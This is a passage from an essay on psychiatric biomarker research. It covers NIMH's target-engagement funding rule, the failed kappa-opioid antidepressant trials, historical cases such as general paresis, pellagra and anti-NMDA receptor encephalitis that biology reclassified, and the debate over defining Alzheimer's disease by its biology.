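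In September a task force of the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology (ACNP), with members from universities, drug companies, NIMH and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), published a position paper. Its main conclusion, as Kuntz (2026) reports in *ACNP Position Paper Lays Out Roadmap for Biomarker-Guided Psychiatric Drug Trials*, is that the bottleneck is no longer simply discovery. Psychiatry has plenty of promising signals but lacks common definitions, standard methods and independent validation. The record of EMBARC and the schizophrenia models partly supports this. Lee, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Advancing Mechanistic Neurobehavioral Biomarkers in Psychiatry*, point to a deeper problem, the lack of a theory with parameters that data could prove wrong. If they are right, standardising the measurements will produce cleaner evidence, but about the wrong quantities.

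### The case for optimism

The best argument for continuing the search starts with evidence that antidepressants work. Singh and Thase cite an analysis of 522 double-blind trials in which all 21 antidepressants beat placebo. A modest average advantage could conceal a large one for some patients, and average results don't show which patients those are. Singh and Thase also cite a study of 2,799 patients in which genetic variants explained 42% of the differences in response to antidepressants. If that is roughly right, response is partly a stable feature of the person and in principle predictable. They caution that such estimates may be too high, and genome-wide studies have not yet found variants that predict response robustly.

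Drug companies could also use a marker long before it is accurate enough for a clinic. The strong predictive marker in the first table concentrates the whole benefit in half of the patients. A company that enrolled only that half would compare response rates of 65% and 35%, and would need about 80 patients instead of 330, though it would have to screen about 160 people to find them. If the marker turned out to be useless, the 80 patients would show only the drug's average advantage. A trial that small would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it, so the company might drop a drug that works.

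Kuntz reports that, according to the task force, many companies don't realize they can already use biomarkers in a drug trial without a lengthy FDA approval process. The task force recommends small, focused studies of blood tests, genetics, EEG and wearable devices, and checking promising markers in existing datasets before paying for a new trial. Its first author, the psychiatrist Sahib Khalsa, says doctors should ask, as in the worked example above, whether knowing the result would lead them to a different and better decision. The task force treats the use of validated markers in routine care as a separate, later step.

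## NIMH's rule that trials must show target engagement

The sixth step in classifying by mechanism is to change a circuit and show that patients get better as a result. This is more demanding than finding a marker that helps a doctor choose a drug, which can be done without knowing why the drug works. In the first half of the 2010s, NIMH made a version of the sixth step a condition of funding. A team that wants money to develop a treatment must name a target, the biological or psychological process that the treatment is supposed to change. It must then show that the treatment changes the target before testing whether changing it relieves symptoms. NIMH calls this the experimental therapeutics approach, and calls evidence that a treatment changed its target "target engagement".

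### What a failed trial can teach

In a conventional trial, researchers compare the symptoms of patients on a treatment with those of patients on placebo. If they find no difference, the idea behind the treatment may be wrong, or the dose may have been too low to test it. Measuring the target as well separates these explanations:

| | Symptoms improved | Symptoms did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| **Target changed** | The idea may be right, so a larger trial makes sense | The idea is probably wrong, at least for these patients |
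| **Target did not change** | The treatment works in some other way, or the improvement was chance | Nobody has tested the idea yet, so a higher dose or a better drug makes sense |

Suppose there is a 50% chance that changing the target relieves symptoms, and an independent 50% chance that the drug changes the target. Suppose also that the trial is large enough to always give the right answer. If the drug fails and nobody measured the target, the chance that changing the target relieves symptoms falls only from 50% to 33%, and another company could reasonably spend years on a similar drug. If the team knows that the target changed, the chance falls to zero. If it knows that the target did not change, the chance stays at 50% and the problem was the drug.

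The top left cell is weaker evidence than it looks, because a randomised trial can show that a treatment caused both changes but not that one caused the other. For example, a sedative that calmed the amygdala and also improved sleep might relieve depression only because patients slept better.

The bottom left cell is awkward for NIMH because a treatment that helps patients through an unknown mechanism is still worth having. Psychiatrists adopted lithium without knowing how it worked, and it would have had trouble meeting a rule that required evidence of target engagement first.

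### The two-phase grant

NIH's *Development of Psychosocial Therapeutic and Preventive Interventions for Mental Disorders*, a call for applications open until October 2027, applies the rule to psychotherapy. Drugs and devices have their own calls, and NIMH planned to spend $27 million on all of these calls in the 2026 financial year.

The grant has two phases, which NIH labels R61 and R33. The first lasts up to two years and tests whether the treatment changes its target. The team must set "go/no-go" milestones in advance and gets the second phase, of up to three years, only if it meets them. In the second phase, the team must show target engagement again and measure how closely changes in the target correlate with changes in symptoms. NIMH does not want this phase to be a definitive test of whether the treatment works, which requires another, larger trial under a different funding call.

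The target of a psychotherapy can be a habit of thought, an emotional response, a way of dealing with other people or activity in a neural circuit. Researchers may measure it with questionnaires, laboratory tasks, heart rate, brain scans or observation, though NIMH encourages them to go beyond self-report. The institute is especially interested in treatments for specific functions or symptoms rather than broad diagnoses. It accepts targets from RDoC and elsewhere.

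For a new therapy meant to help people with anhedonia respond to reward, a project might go like this:

1. The team chooses a measure of the target, such as how hard people will work for a payment, and checks that the measure can pick up a change.
2. It writes a manual for therapists and tries out different numbers of sessions, which are the "dose".
3. It sets a milestone, for example a significantly larger gain on the task than patients make in a comparison therapy.
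4. If the therapy meets the milestone, the team repeats the test in more patients and checks whether those who gained most on the task also came to enjoy life more.

The choice of measure matters more here than in a drug trial, because a psychological target can overlap with the symptom. If a therapy aims to reduce hopeless thoughts and the depression scale also measures them, the target and the outcome are nearly the same thing and will improve together whatever the mechanism. Measuring the target with a task or a physiological recording avoids this problem.

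Small first phases can also stop good treatments. With 30 patients in each group, a therapy that truly improved the target by half a standard deviation would produce a significant difference only about half the time. Otherwise it would appear not to engage the target. Requiring a second demonstration helps protect NIMH from being misled by a chance success, but the design has no way to recover a good treatment that fails the first phase by chance.

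NIMH accepts that innovative projects may fail their milestones more often than ordinary ones. To judge the rule as a whole, we would need to know how many projects have stopped at the first phase, why they stopped, and what became of the others. The available figures are less direct. Morris and colleagues cite an analysis in which trials of conditions outside the DSM grew faster between 2007 and 2018 than trials of any category of disorder. This suggests that interests are changing, but it doesn't show how often targets turned out to be right.

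Their best example of the approach is a single drug trial. They also mention a study in which magnetic stimulation of a brain region involved in movement reduced slowness in patients with schizophrenia or depression, a result that fits RDoC's newest domain. Companies later tested the drug and a closely related one in thousands of patients.

### The kappa-opioid blocker

The drug, now called aticaprant, blocks kappa-opioid receptors. In animals, activating these receptors reduces dopamine release in the ventral striatum, part of the reward circuit. Blocking them might therefore strengthen the response to reward and relieve anhedonia.

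Researchers had learned almost nothing from an early trial in treatment-resistant depression. *The opioid system in depression*, a review, reports that they stopped it with eight patients because recruitment was too slow.

NIMH then funded a better test through its "fast-fail" programme, which applies the same logic to drugs. Andrew Krystal, who co-led the study, gives his reasoning in *Accelerating Psychiatric Drug Development*, an article from the research charity BBRF. Phase 2 trials are the first tests of whether a drug works in patients. He says they often recruit too few people to show whether the drug will succeed in the much larger phase 3 trials that regulators require.

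Fast-fail trials measure something closer to the drug's action than symptoms are. If a drug shifts a brain measure by 0.6 standard deviations, researchers need about 44 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If it shifts symptoms by only 0.3, they need about 175. This reduction in patients depends on the brain measure being reasonably reliable, and many brain measures are not.

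In the resulting trial, FAST-MAS, Krystal, Pizzagalli and colleagues gave 45 patients 10 milligrams of the drug a day and 44 a placebo for eight weeks (*A randomized proof-of-mechanism trial*, 2020). Following RDoC, they recruited patients who had anhedonia and any of several mood or anxiety disorders. Before and after treatment, the patients lay in a scanner and played a game in which they could win or lose money. The main outcome was activity in the ventral striatum while they waited for a possible win.

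The drug raised activity in the target, the ventral striatum, compared with placebo. According to *Pharmacological Monotherapy for Depressive Disorders*, anhedonia also improved more on the drug than on placebo, but depression and anxiety did not. Pizzagalli, Smoski and colleagues (2020), in *Selective kappa-opioid antagonism ameliorates anhedonic behavior*, add that patients on the drug were better at learning which responses brought rewards. So a scan, a behavioural task and a questionnaire, which often disagree, all favoured the drug. This was a clear "go" under NIMH's rule, and NIMH's *Fast-Fail Trial Shows New Approach to Identifying Brain Targets* quotes a hope that such studies would make it less risky to develop psychiatric drugs.

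The result for depression was less reassuring, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. With 89 patients, it had only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, the benefit found in a later phase 2 trial. In the later trial, 181 patients with depression took aticaprant or placebo on top of an antidepressant that had not worked well enough. *Efficacy and safety of aticaprant, a kappa receptor antagonist*, which reports the results, says anhedonia is of interest because patients whose core symptoms persist take longer to recover and relapse more easily.

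### Phase 3

Johnson & Johnson had listed the drug among products that could each earn $1 billion to $5 billion a year at their peak, according to pharmaphorum's *One of J&J's blockbuster depression hopes has flamed out*. The drug's phase 3 programme, VENTURA, had five studies. Another company, Neumora, tested a similar drug, navacaprant, in three trials called KOASTAL.

All the trials in the table below measured depression after about six weeks on a clinician-rated scale from 0 to 60, where a larger fall means more improvement:

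| Trial | Patients analysed | Average fall on the drug | Average fall on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| VENTURA-1 (aticaprant) | 313 | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| VENTURA-2 (aticaprant) | 313 | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| VENTURA-7 (aticaprant, stopped early) | 68 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| KOASTAL-2 (navacaprant) | 430 | 12.2 | 12.0 |
| KOASTAL-3 (navacaprant) | 422 | 10.1 | 10.8 |

The VENTURA-1 figures come from the EU Clinical Trials Register's *Randomized, Double-blind, Multicenter, Parallel-group, Placebo-controlled Study* (2025), and the VENTURA-2 figures from the register's *A Randomized, Double-blind, Multicenter, Parallel-group, Placebo-controlled Study* (2025). Neither difference was close to significant (p = 0.47 and 0.67).

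These trials were large enough for their 95% confidence intervals to exclude an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, which would be nearly four points on the scale. The largest benefit within the interval is 3.2 points in VENTURA-1 and 3.0 in VENTURA-2. Combining the two trials gives a benefit of about 0.7 points, with an interval from 2.4 points better than placebo to 1.0 point worse.

Johnson & Johnson (2025) ended the aticaprant programme in March 2025 for "insufficient efficacy in the target patient population" and said it would look for other uses for the drug. The decision also cut short the VENTURA-7 trial. The Priority Review's *Aticaprant had -8.1 versus -9.6 MADRS change* (2026) summarises that trial's results from the US trial registry.

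Navacaprant did no better. It failed in KOASTAL-1, which reported at the start of 2025 (Sagonowsky, 2026, *Neumora to lay off 35% of staff*). Neumora then changed how it ran the other two trials. Among the 426 patients who enrolled after those changes, the average improvement was 12.1 points on both the drug and placebo (Neumora, 2026). The company stopped developing the drug in June 2026. BioPharma Dive's *Neumora depression drug fails; EnGene to cut 50% of staff* (2026) describes this class of drugs as once promising.

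### Which cell the failure belongs in

The programme began with a target measure, but VENTURA-1 had no brain measure among its endpoints. It recorded symptoms, work and social life, so its result could belong in either cell on the right of the two-by-two table. The drug may have strengthened the response to reward without lifting depression, in which case the idea was wrong. Or it may not have affected the circuit in these patients, who took it for six weeks on top of another antidepressant, whereas the FAST-MAS patients took it for eight weeks.

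The first explanation seems more likely. The dose was 10 milligrams in both trials, and FAST-MAS had found no clear benefit for depression. The reward circuit may affect anhedonia, which may be only a small part of what makes people depressed. Changing the target would then relieve anhedonia and little else.

A defender of the drug could add that the companies tested the wrong outcome, but the trials' anhedonia results give that argument little support. *Research agenda to advance anhedonia assessment, understanding and treatment*, the 2026 report of an expert meeting, says that most trials treat anhedonia as a secondary outcome and measure it crudely, and asks for trials that make it the main one. The VENTURA trials measured anhedonia with a 17-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 68. Patients on aticaprant improved by 12.0 points in VENTURA-1, compared with 10.5 on placebo, and by 8.8 compared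 with 8.2 in VENTURA-2. The differences favour the drug, but they are so small that chance could easily explain them.

The third possibility is that the original finding was partly luck. It was an effect on the ventral striatum in 89 people, and results like that often shrink when repeated. In *Selective KOR antagonist alters functional patch sizes in individualized brain system*, Fung, Potash and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the FAST-MAS scans and warned that differences between individual brains may limit how well the average finding applies to any one patient. Their analysis uses the same patients, so it cannot confirm the effect.

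Scanning even 90 of the VENTURA patients before and after treatment would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, and would have cost little compared with a phase 3 programme. But NIMH's rule applies only to researchers the institute funds. A company seeking approval for a drug has to show regulators that patients improve, so it has little reason to pay for a measurement that matters mainly if the drug fails.

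### Complaints about the rule

Many clinicians and psychotherapy researchers think NIMH focuses too much on mechanisms and too little on trials that would help patients soon. A doctor wants to know whether one therapy works better than another, or how to deliver a proven therapy in a rural clinic. Answering these questions doesn't require a new target. The complaint is part of a wider dispute over how NIMH spends its money.

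NIMH replies that the early-stage call is one of a series. NIMH sends proposals to adapt a proven therapy to new settings, or to help patients stick to it, to separate calls for effectiveness research. That answers the charge that such trials are ineligible, but not the charge that they get too little money. Settling the second charge would require knowing how much was spent under each call.

The call also rules out treatments that act directly on poverty or violence, although researchers may use such hardships to identify people at risk. This is a reasonable limit for a grant about psychotherapy, but in Marek's study of American children, brain connections were most strongly linked to social and economic circumstances. The rule therefore steers researchers away from changing the circumstances most closely tied to what their scans measure.

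The other complaint is that the targets are poorly supported. NIMH requires empirical support, but evidence that a target is associated with a symptom or with risk can be enough. Most studies reporting brain-symptom associations have been too small to establish them, and even a solid association does not show that changing the target will change the symptom. If most targets are wrong, careful tests of target engagement will mostly confirm that researchers can change things that don't affect symptoms.

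NIMH could fairly answer that this is the reason for the rule. Testing a wrong target takes a project of up to five years, and a trial designed to be informative whatever its result should stop others from repeating the mistake. This argument holds if teams publish their negative results and the second phase is large enough to detect when a treatment changes the target but not the symptoms. The kappa-opioid drugs are a warning about the second condition. FAST-MAS passed its test, but it took several more trials and more than 1,500 patients to find that the drugs do not relieve depression.

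## Syndromes that biology did reclassify

Doctors have sometimes done what RDoC's founders hoped for. They started with patients whose behaviour had changed, found a biological cause, developed a test or treatment for it and changed the diagnosis. They did this mostly without brain scans, and often with very few patients.

### General paresis

General paresis, also called general paralysis of the insane, usually began with a change in personality and a slight tremor. Patients later developed mania or depression, slurred speech and dementia. Clayton (2025), in *Malaria therapy for neurosyphilis at Mont Park Hospital for the insane*, reports that around 1900 it could account for up to a fifth of the men admitted to asylums, and that about 80% of patients died within four years. The French doctor Antoine Bayle found inflammation in the brains of such patients in 1822, as Nitrini (2023) recounts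 in *The past, present and future of Alzheimer's disease*, but it took another 90 years to find the cause.

Doctors suspected that syphilis caused general paresis long before they could prove it. Frederick Peterson's *The Relation of Syphilis to General Paresis* (1894) reported a history of syphilis in 60% to 70% of patients, seven to ten times the rate in other forms of insanity. Peterson still concluded that general paresis was not a syphilitic disease, because the other 30% to 40% had no such history. He thought that syphilis weakened people, and that drink, heredity, sexual excess and mental strain then brought on the disease.

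Other doctors noted that syphilis treatments did nothing for general paresis and concluded that the disease followed syphilis but was not a form of it (*The Passing of Parasyphilis*, 1914). W. Ford Robertson, who directed the laboratory of the Scottish asylums, blamed a different bacterium, which he thought entered through the gut (*The Pathology of General Paralysis of the Insane*, 1906).

These objections were reasonable, but the conclusions were wrong. In *The Butyric Acid Test for Syphilis*, Noguchi and Moore (1909) examined the spinal fluid of 60 patients with general paresis and 34 with other mental disorders. The white cell count was raised in 55 of the patients with paresis and 2 of the others. The Wassermann reaction, a new test for syphilis, was positive in 44 of the patients with paresis and 6 of the others. Their summary gives about 3% for other psychoses, which does not match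 their table. Among patients with general paresis or a related disease of the spinal cord, the Wassermann test was positive in 72% of those with a history of syphilis and 62.5% of those without. Most of Peterson's patients with no history had probably caught syphilis without knowing or admitting it.

Noguchi and Moore then found the syphilis bacterium in patients' brains, as they reported in *A Demonstration of Treponema Pallidum in the Brain* (1913). By 1914 Noguchi had found it in 48 of 200 brains. That is only 24%, but the bacteria were sparse and hard to see, and finding a known pathogen in the diseased tissue is much stronger evidence than a correlation. Doctors had rejected the correct idea because the drugs failed, but the drugs failed because they did not work on syphilis at this stage.

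The first celebrated treatment for general paresis shows how patient selection can make a treatment look more effective than it is. In 1917 the Viennese psychiatrist Julius Wagner-Jauregg began infecting patients with malaria to give them a high fever, and he won a Nobel Prize for it in 1927. The Australian psychiatrist Reginald Ellery reported that 42% of his 90 malaria patients had gone home. He had treated anyone with signs of syphilis in the nervous system, including milder forms, but compared them with older groups of committed patients who had general paresis. Clayton checked Ellery's records. Of the voluntary patients, 41% had a diagnosis of general paresis and 86% were discharged by mid-1929. Of the involuntary patients, 84% had that diagnosis and 22% were discharged.

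Some of his patients may not have had syphilis. The hospitals' Wassermann test was positive in 24% of new admissions in 1929 and in 15.6% the next year, after Ellery introduced a more accurate method. A new test changes who gets the diagnosis, so recorded results can improve even if the treatment does nothing.

Penicillin had replaced malaria as the treatment for general paresis by the 1950s. It cures the disease if doctors give it early, but they do not always recognise the disease in time. *Clinical and neuropsychological characteristics of general paresis misdiagnosed as primary psychiatric disease* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2016) describes patients who still receive a psychiatric diagnosis first.

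### Pellagra

Pellagra causes a rash, diarrhoea, dementia and eventually death. The dementia can resemble schizophrenia, with hallucinations and delusions, according to *Nutrition Information Briefs*. Gaspar Casal described the disease in Spain in 1735, and *Pellagrous encephalopathy presenting as alcohol withdrawal delirium* notes that doctors linked it with poverty from the beginning.

After 1906, pellagra spread through the American South, at first mainly among people in asylums, prisons and orphanages. Most doctors thought it was an infection because the victims lived close together. But researchers could not transmit it to animals or human volunteers, as *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease* recounts. Joseph Goldberger of the US Public Health Service took over the investigation in 1914 and noticed that the staff of these institutions did not get it.

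Goldberger suspected that diet caused pellagra. According to *Pellagra*, a history in German, he arranged for two orphanages and an old people's home to serve meat, milk and vegetables instead of a maize-based diet. The sick residents recovered and the healthy ones stayed well. He then tried to induce the disease at a Mississippi prison farm, where eleven healthy convicts agreed to live mainly on cereals in return for their release. Six developed the rash and mild nervous and digestive symptoms (*Public Health Service Discovers Cause and Cure of Pellagra*, 1915).

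Eleven men is a tiny sample, but the two experiments showed that Goldberger could both prevent pellagra and produce it. Many southern doctors were unconvinced. At their annual meeting, one of his colleagues pointed out that the convicts' diet was almost identical to what every poor person in the South ate (*Scintillations from the Pellagra Symposium*, 1915).

In the late 1930s biochemists identified the missing nutrient as niacin, a B vitamin, and adding it to flour nearly eliminated pellagra in the United States. Even the dementia responds to niacin within hours. These discoveries required no brain measurements. Goldberger's most important observation was about who ate what. None of RDoC's seven units of analysis covers diet, although its leaders now give the environment more weight.

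### Narcolepsy and Rett syndrome

People with narcolepsy fall asleep suddenly during the day. Many also have cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle strength that laughter or strong emotion can trigger. The French doctor Jean-Baptiste Gélineau named narcolepsy in 1880.

In 1998 two teams discovered orexin, a signalling molecule made by a small group of cells deep in the brain. A year later, researchers saw mice without orexin collapse as if they had cataplexy, and others traced inherited narcolepsy in dogs to a faulty orexin receptor. In 2000 Nishino and colleagues measured orexin in the spinal fluid of nine patients with narcolepsy and eight controls. They detected it in all the controls but only two of the patients. Post-mortem studies that year showed that patients had lost about 85% to 95% of their orexin cells.

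The finding also led doctors to divide narcolepsy into two types, because most patients with cataplexy lack orexin, while most of those without it have normal levels. For decades doctors could treat only the symptoms, mainly with stimulants and a strong sedative at night. In 2025 oveporexton, a drug that activates an orexin receptor, worked better than placebo in phase 3 trials.

The Austrian paediatrician Andreas Rett described his syndrome in 1966. The girls he saw had seemed to develop normally for months, then lost their speech and the use of their hands, which they wrung constantly. The DSM later listed the syndrome beside autism. In 1999 Amir and colleagues found mutations in a single gene, MECP2, in 5 of 21 girls with no family history of the syndrome. None of the five had inherited the mutation from her parents. Later searches found mutations in about 95% of girls with the typical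 form.

In 2007 researchers reversed many of the symptoms of Rett syndrome in mice by switching the Mecp2 gene back on. No treatment has yet done as much for patients. Trofinetide, which US regulators approved in 2023, modestly eases some symptoms but does not repair the gene.

DSM-5 dropped Rett syndrome as a separate diagnosis, but the specialists who revised its criteria in 2010 still based them on symptoms rather than the gene. A few people have a mutation without the syndrome, and a few have the syndrome without a known mutation, so doctors still diagnose it from symptoms and use the genetic test to confirm it.

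### Anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis

In 2007 the neurologist Josep Dalmau and colleagues described young women who became paranoid or agitated over days or weeks and then had seizures, abnormal movements and trouble breathing. All had a teratoma, a type of tumour, usually in an ovary. Their immune systems were making antibodies against NMDA receptors, which nerve cells use to communicate. In Dalmau's 2008 series of 100 patients, 77 saw a psychiatrist first.

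The antibody test is very accurate. In 2014 Gresa-Arribas and colleagues found the antibodies in the spinal fluid of all 250 patients they tested and none of 100 controls. The result is partly circular because doctors use the antibodies to make the diagnosis, but if the antibodies were common in other people, some of the controls would have had them.

Treatment aims to suppress the immune system and remove any tumour. The review *Anti-N-methyl-d-aspartate receptor encephalitis* describes a study of 577 patients in which 53% improved within four weeks of starting immunotherapy, and 97% of those had a good outcome at two years. Patients who did not respond at first did better if doctors moved on to stronger drugs. The study was not randomised, so some patients might have recovered anyway. However, mice infused with patients' antibodies developed memory problems that faded after the infusions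 stopped, which greatly strengthens the case that the antibodies cause symptoms.

The disease turned out to be broader than the first cases suggested. *Long-Term Prognosis of Patients With Anti-N-Methyl-D-Aspartate Receptor Encephalitis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) reports teratomas in only 21 of 192 patients at a Chinese hospital. Doctors may also miss the disease in people who already have a psychiatric diagnosis. *Clinical characteristics of anti-N-methyl-d-aspartate receptor encephalitis* describes 14 such patients, 12 of whom improved significantly after treatment.

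### How large the differences were

| Condition | Marker | Patients with it | Comparison group with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General paresis | Raised cell count in spinal fluid | 55 of 60 | 2 of 34 |
| Narcolepsy | No detectable orexin in spinal fluid | 7 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| Rett syndrome | New mutation in MECP2 | 5 of 21 at first, later about 95% | None of the five girls' parents |
| Anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis | Antibodies in spinal fluid | 250 of 250 | 0 of 100 |

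Pellagra has no row because Goldberger identified it by diet and not by a marker.

To compare the general paresis result with the brain-wide studies, we can score each patient 1 or 0 for the disease and 1 or 0 for a raised cell count. The correlation between the two is 0.84. The largest brain-wide correlation that Marek and colleagues could replicate in 2022 was 0.16. By the sample-size formula, a study needs about nine people to detect a correlation of 0.84 and about 2,200 to detect one of 0.06.

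The comparison somewhat favors the older study, because Noguchi and Moore chose patients whose diagnosis was reasonably certain. A survey of ordinary people, few of whom would have the disease, would have given a lower figure. Winter and colleagues' attempt to tell people with depression from healthy volunteers is a fairer comparison for the cell count, because it also compared two groups. The cell count has a balanced accuracy of 93%, while the best of their 2.4 million models reached 62%.

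### Alzheimer's disease

In 1906 the German psychiatrist Alfred Hoche complained that attempts to explain mental illness by examining brains had been disappointing. Alois Alzheimer replied that his patient Auguste Deter had just died after years of dementia, and that he intended to show that changes in her brain had caused it. That November he presented slides showing plaques scattered through her cortex and tangles inside the nerve cells.

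Oskar Fischer, working in Prague, provided the other early evidence. In 1907 he reported plaques in 12 of 16 patients with senile dementia and in none of 65 other people, most of whom had general paresis. The correlation between plaques and senile dementia is again 0.84. The four patients without plaques had only mild symptoms.

Deter was 51 when Alzheimer first examined her. For decades doctors considered Alzheimer's disease a rare dementia of middle age and blamed hardened arteries for dementia in old people. By the 1970s post-mortem studies had convinced them that most old people with dementia had the same disease as Deter. In the 1980s researchers identified the proteins involved, beta-amyloid in the plaques and an altered form of tau in the tangles.

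Doctors can now detect these proteins in living people with brain scans, spinal fluid or blood. In May 2025 the FDA cleared the first blood test, for people aged 55 and over who have symptoms. The evidence came from 499 people with cognitive impairment. About 92% of those with a positive result had amyloid according to a scan or spinal fluid test, and about 97% of those with a negative result did not. Just under a fifth got an unclear result. These figures measure how well the test detects amyloid, not the chance that a healthy person with a positive result will develop dementia.

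#### Whether the marker is the disease

In 2024 a working group convened by the Alzheimer's Association published criteria that define Alzheimer's disease by its biology. Under these criteria, someone with an abnormal result on a core test, such as an amyloid scan or an accurate blood test, has the disease whether or not they have symptoms.

The International Working Group, another panel of specialists, disagreed the same year, recommending that doctors diagnose the disease only in people with both symptoms and markers. It classes people with markers but normal cognition as "at risk", except for a smaller group at very high risk, whom it calls "presymptomatic". In the historical review *Diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease in asymptomatic individuals*, the Brazilian neurologist Nitrini (2026) argues that it would be outrageous to tell symptom-free people that they have Alzheimer's disease without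 explaining the term's new meaning.

The gap is smaller in practice because the Alzheimer's Association group also advises against routinely testing people without symptoms. But research studies do test such people, and someone has to decide what to tell them.

There are good arguments for defining Alzheimer's biologically. Doctors rightly diagnose cancer before it causes symptoms. Amyloid starts to build up many years before memory fails, so treatment may need to start early to do much good. Diagnosis from symptoms is also often wrong. In trials of an earlier drug, bapineuzumab, about a third of the participants without the main risk gene for Alzheimer's turned out to have no amyloid.

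Many people with amyloid never develop dementia. A large analysis by Jansen and colleagues (2015) found amyloid in about 10% of people with normal cognition at age 50 and 44% at age 90. A woman with amyloid and no other sign of the disease has Alzheimer's disease under the 2024 criteria, but Brookmeyer and Abdalla estimated in 2018 that her chance of ever developing Alzheimer's dementia is 29% at age 65 and about 8% at age 90. The chance is lower at 90 because she will probably die of something else first.

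Suppose doctors screened 1,000 healthy 65-year-old women, 200 of whom have amyloid, with a test that is right 90% of the time. It would flag 180 women with amyloid and 80 without it. If the 29% estimate is right, about 52 of these 260 women, or one in five, would develop dementia because of the amyloid.

Testing for tau as well as amyloid improves prediction considerably. A 2022 study by Ossenkoppele and colleagues followed 1,325 people with normal cognition for several years. Compared with people who had neither protein, those with amyloid alone developed cognitive impairment at about 2.4 times the rate, and those who also had tau across the outer brain did so at about 19 times the rate. This supports the International Working Group's decision to separate people at very high risk from the rest.

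Nitrini compares Alzheimer's disease today with syphilis a century ago. A positive blood test for syphilis brought stigma and a terror of general paresis, though most people who really were infected never developed it. Those with changes in their spinal fluid were at much higher risk. Doctors can now treat people with these changes with penicillin, and the cell count in the fluid falls quickly if the treatment has worked. No marker yet shows so quickly whether an Alzheimer's treatment has worked, so researchers have to wait for slow changes in memory and daily functioning.

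The treatments are also much weaker than penicillin. In the main trial of lecanemab, an antibody against amyloid, 1,795 people with early symptoms took the drug or placebo for 18 months. The drug removed about 70% of the amyloid visible on scans. Patients on it got worse by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.66 on placebo. In terms of NIMH's rule, the drug engaged its target very well but had little effect on symptoms. Amyloid may start a process that later continues without it, or it may be only one of several causes.

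Treating people before they have symptoms would help distinguish these explanations. One such trial, of the antibody solanezumab, failed in 2023, but solanezumab, unlike lecanemab, does not clear plaques. Nitrini wrote in May 2026 that nobody had yet published results for the approved antibodies in people without symptoms.

For now the International Working Group has the better argument about people with amyloid alone, since most of them never develop dementia and so gain little from a diagnosis. The Alzheimer's Association definition is more useful to researchers, who need to recruit people early. It would become better for patients too if a drug were shown to prevent dementia, as penicillin was for people with syphilis.

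### What the successes share

In most of these cases, doctors had described the syndrome closely before anyone found the cause. Ford Robertson was wrong about the cause of general paresis, but he could still call its clinical course well defined. Researchers could recognise narcolepsy in a mouse only because they knew what cataplexy looked like. The exception is anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, which Dalmau and colleagues described together with its cause, though it helped that their patients were so alike.

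Apart from narcolepsy, these cases started with a syndrome or with sick people, which is awkward for RDoC because it asks researchers to start from normal functions and work towards disorder. Narcolepsy comes closest to that route, since the discovery of orexin was basic science. But none of these syndromes was a checklist like the DSM's nine symptoms of depression. They had unusual features that rarely occur by chance, such as cataplexy or constant hand-wringing, whereas most people have slept badly or felt worthless at some time.

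All the successes also had one large cause, whereas many small genetic effects lie behind schizophrenia or depression. That cause was not always sufficient on its own. Most people with syphilis never developed general paresis, and five of Goldberger's eleven convicts stayed well. Not every marker was specific, either. About 98% of people with narcolepsy and cataplexy carry a particular immune gene variant, but so does roughly a quarter of the general population, and only about one carrier in 500 has the disease. Nobody proposes to diagnose narcolepsy from the gene, and researchers had a more direct marker in orexin, much as tau is a better guide than amyloid alone.

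Proof by intervention is the feature with the most exceptions. Goldberger had such proof for pellagra within about a year. For general paresis it came some thirty years after the bacterium was found, and for Rett syndrome it exists only in animals. Treatment results could also mislead doctors. The failure of the older syphilis drugs made a correct theory look wrong, and patients' responses to malaria therapy made a doubtful treatment look effective. Experiments were most convincing when researchers could produce the condition as well as relieve it, as they did with pellagra and with the antibodies in mice. Alzheimer's disease has a well-described syndrome and a large difference in the brain, but amyloid is too common in healthy people and removing it helps patients too little.

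### Where the reclassified conditions go

Dukart and colleagues point out that anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis and Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body, moved from psychiatry to neurology once doctors had reliable biomarkers for them. General paresis moved to neurology and infectious disease, and pellagra to nutrition.

Counting psychiatry's successes is therefore misleading, because a condition tends to leave the field when someone explains it. DSM-5 has accepted a low orexin level as a diagnostic criterion for narcolepsy since 2013, but most people think of narcolepsy as a sleep disorder. Nautilus leaves it out when it reports that Alzheimer's is the only psychiatric condition with valid biomarkers.

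This history is also biased in the opposite direction, because it includes only conditions that someone solved. Failed explanations, such as Ford Robertson's bacterium, are mostly forgotten. Over the past century, the conditions that were easiest to explain have also moved out of psychiatry, so those that remain probably lack a single large cause.

The recent successes are also much smaller. General paresis could account for a fifth of an asylum's male admissions. About 1.5 people per million develop anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis each year, compared with roughly 150 per million for schizophrenia. Even if all the encephalitis patients would otherwise have been diagnosed with schizophrenia, the discovery would have removed about 1% of new schizophrenia cases.

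## Clinical and philosophical objections to circuit-based classification

If the conditions that remain in psychiatry have many small causes, better scans and larger samples might still uncover those causes in time. But some critics argue that a classification based on circuits would be flawed even if researchers could measure every circuit perfectly, because it would leave out something psychiatrists need.

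Many of these objections appeared together in February 2014, when World Psychiatry published a paper by Cuthbert with a set of commentaries. Allen Frances, who had led the work on DSM-IV, titled his commentary "RDoC is necessary, but very oversold", and another commentator used the title "Road to nowhere".

### The experience behind the symptoms

The psychiatrist Josef Parnas asked in his commentary whether RDoC was psychiatry without a psyche. Parnas (2014), in *The RDoC program*, accuses the framework of "type-type" reductionism, the assumption that each kind of mental state corresponds to one kind of brain state. He works in the tradition of phenomenological psychiatry, which studies how experience is structured from the patient's point of view. Its case against both the DSM and RDoC goes roughly like this:

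1. Some disorders consist mainly of a change in how people experience themselves and the world, and the separate symptoms grow out of that change.
2. A checklist records the symptoms one at a time, and a scan records no experience at all.
3. A classification that omits the defining feature of a disorder will group together patients who are unlike each other.
4. Therefore neither checklists nor circuits can identify these disorders unless someone describes the experience first.

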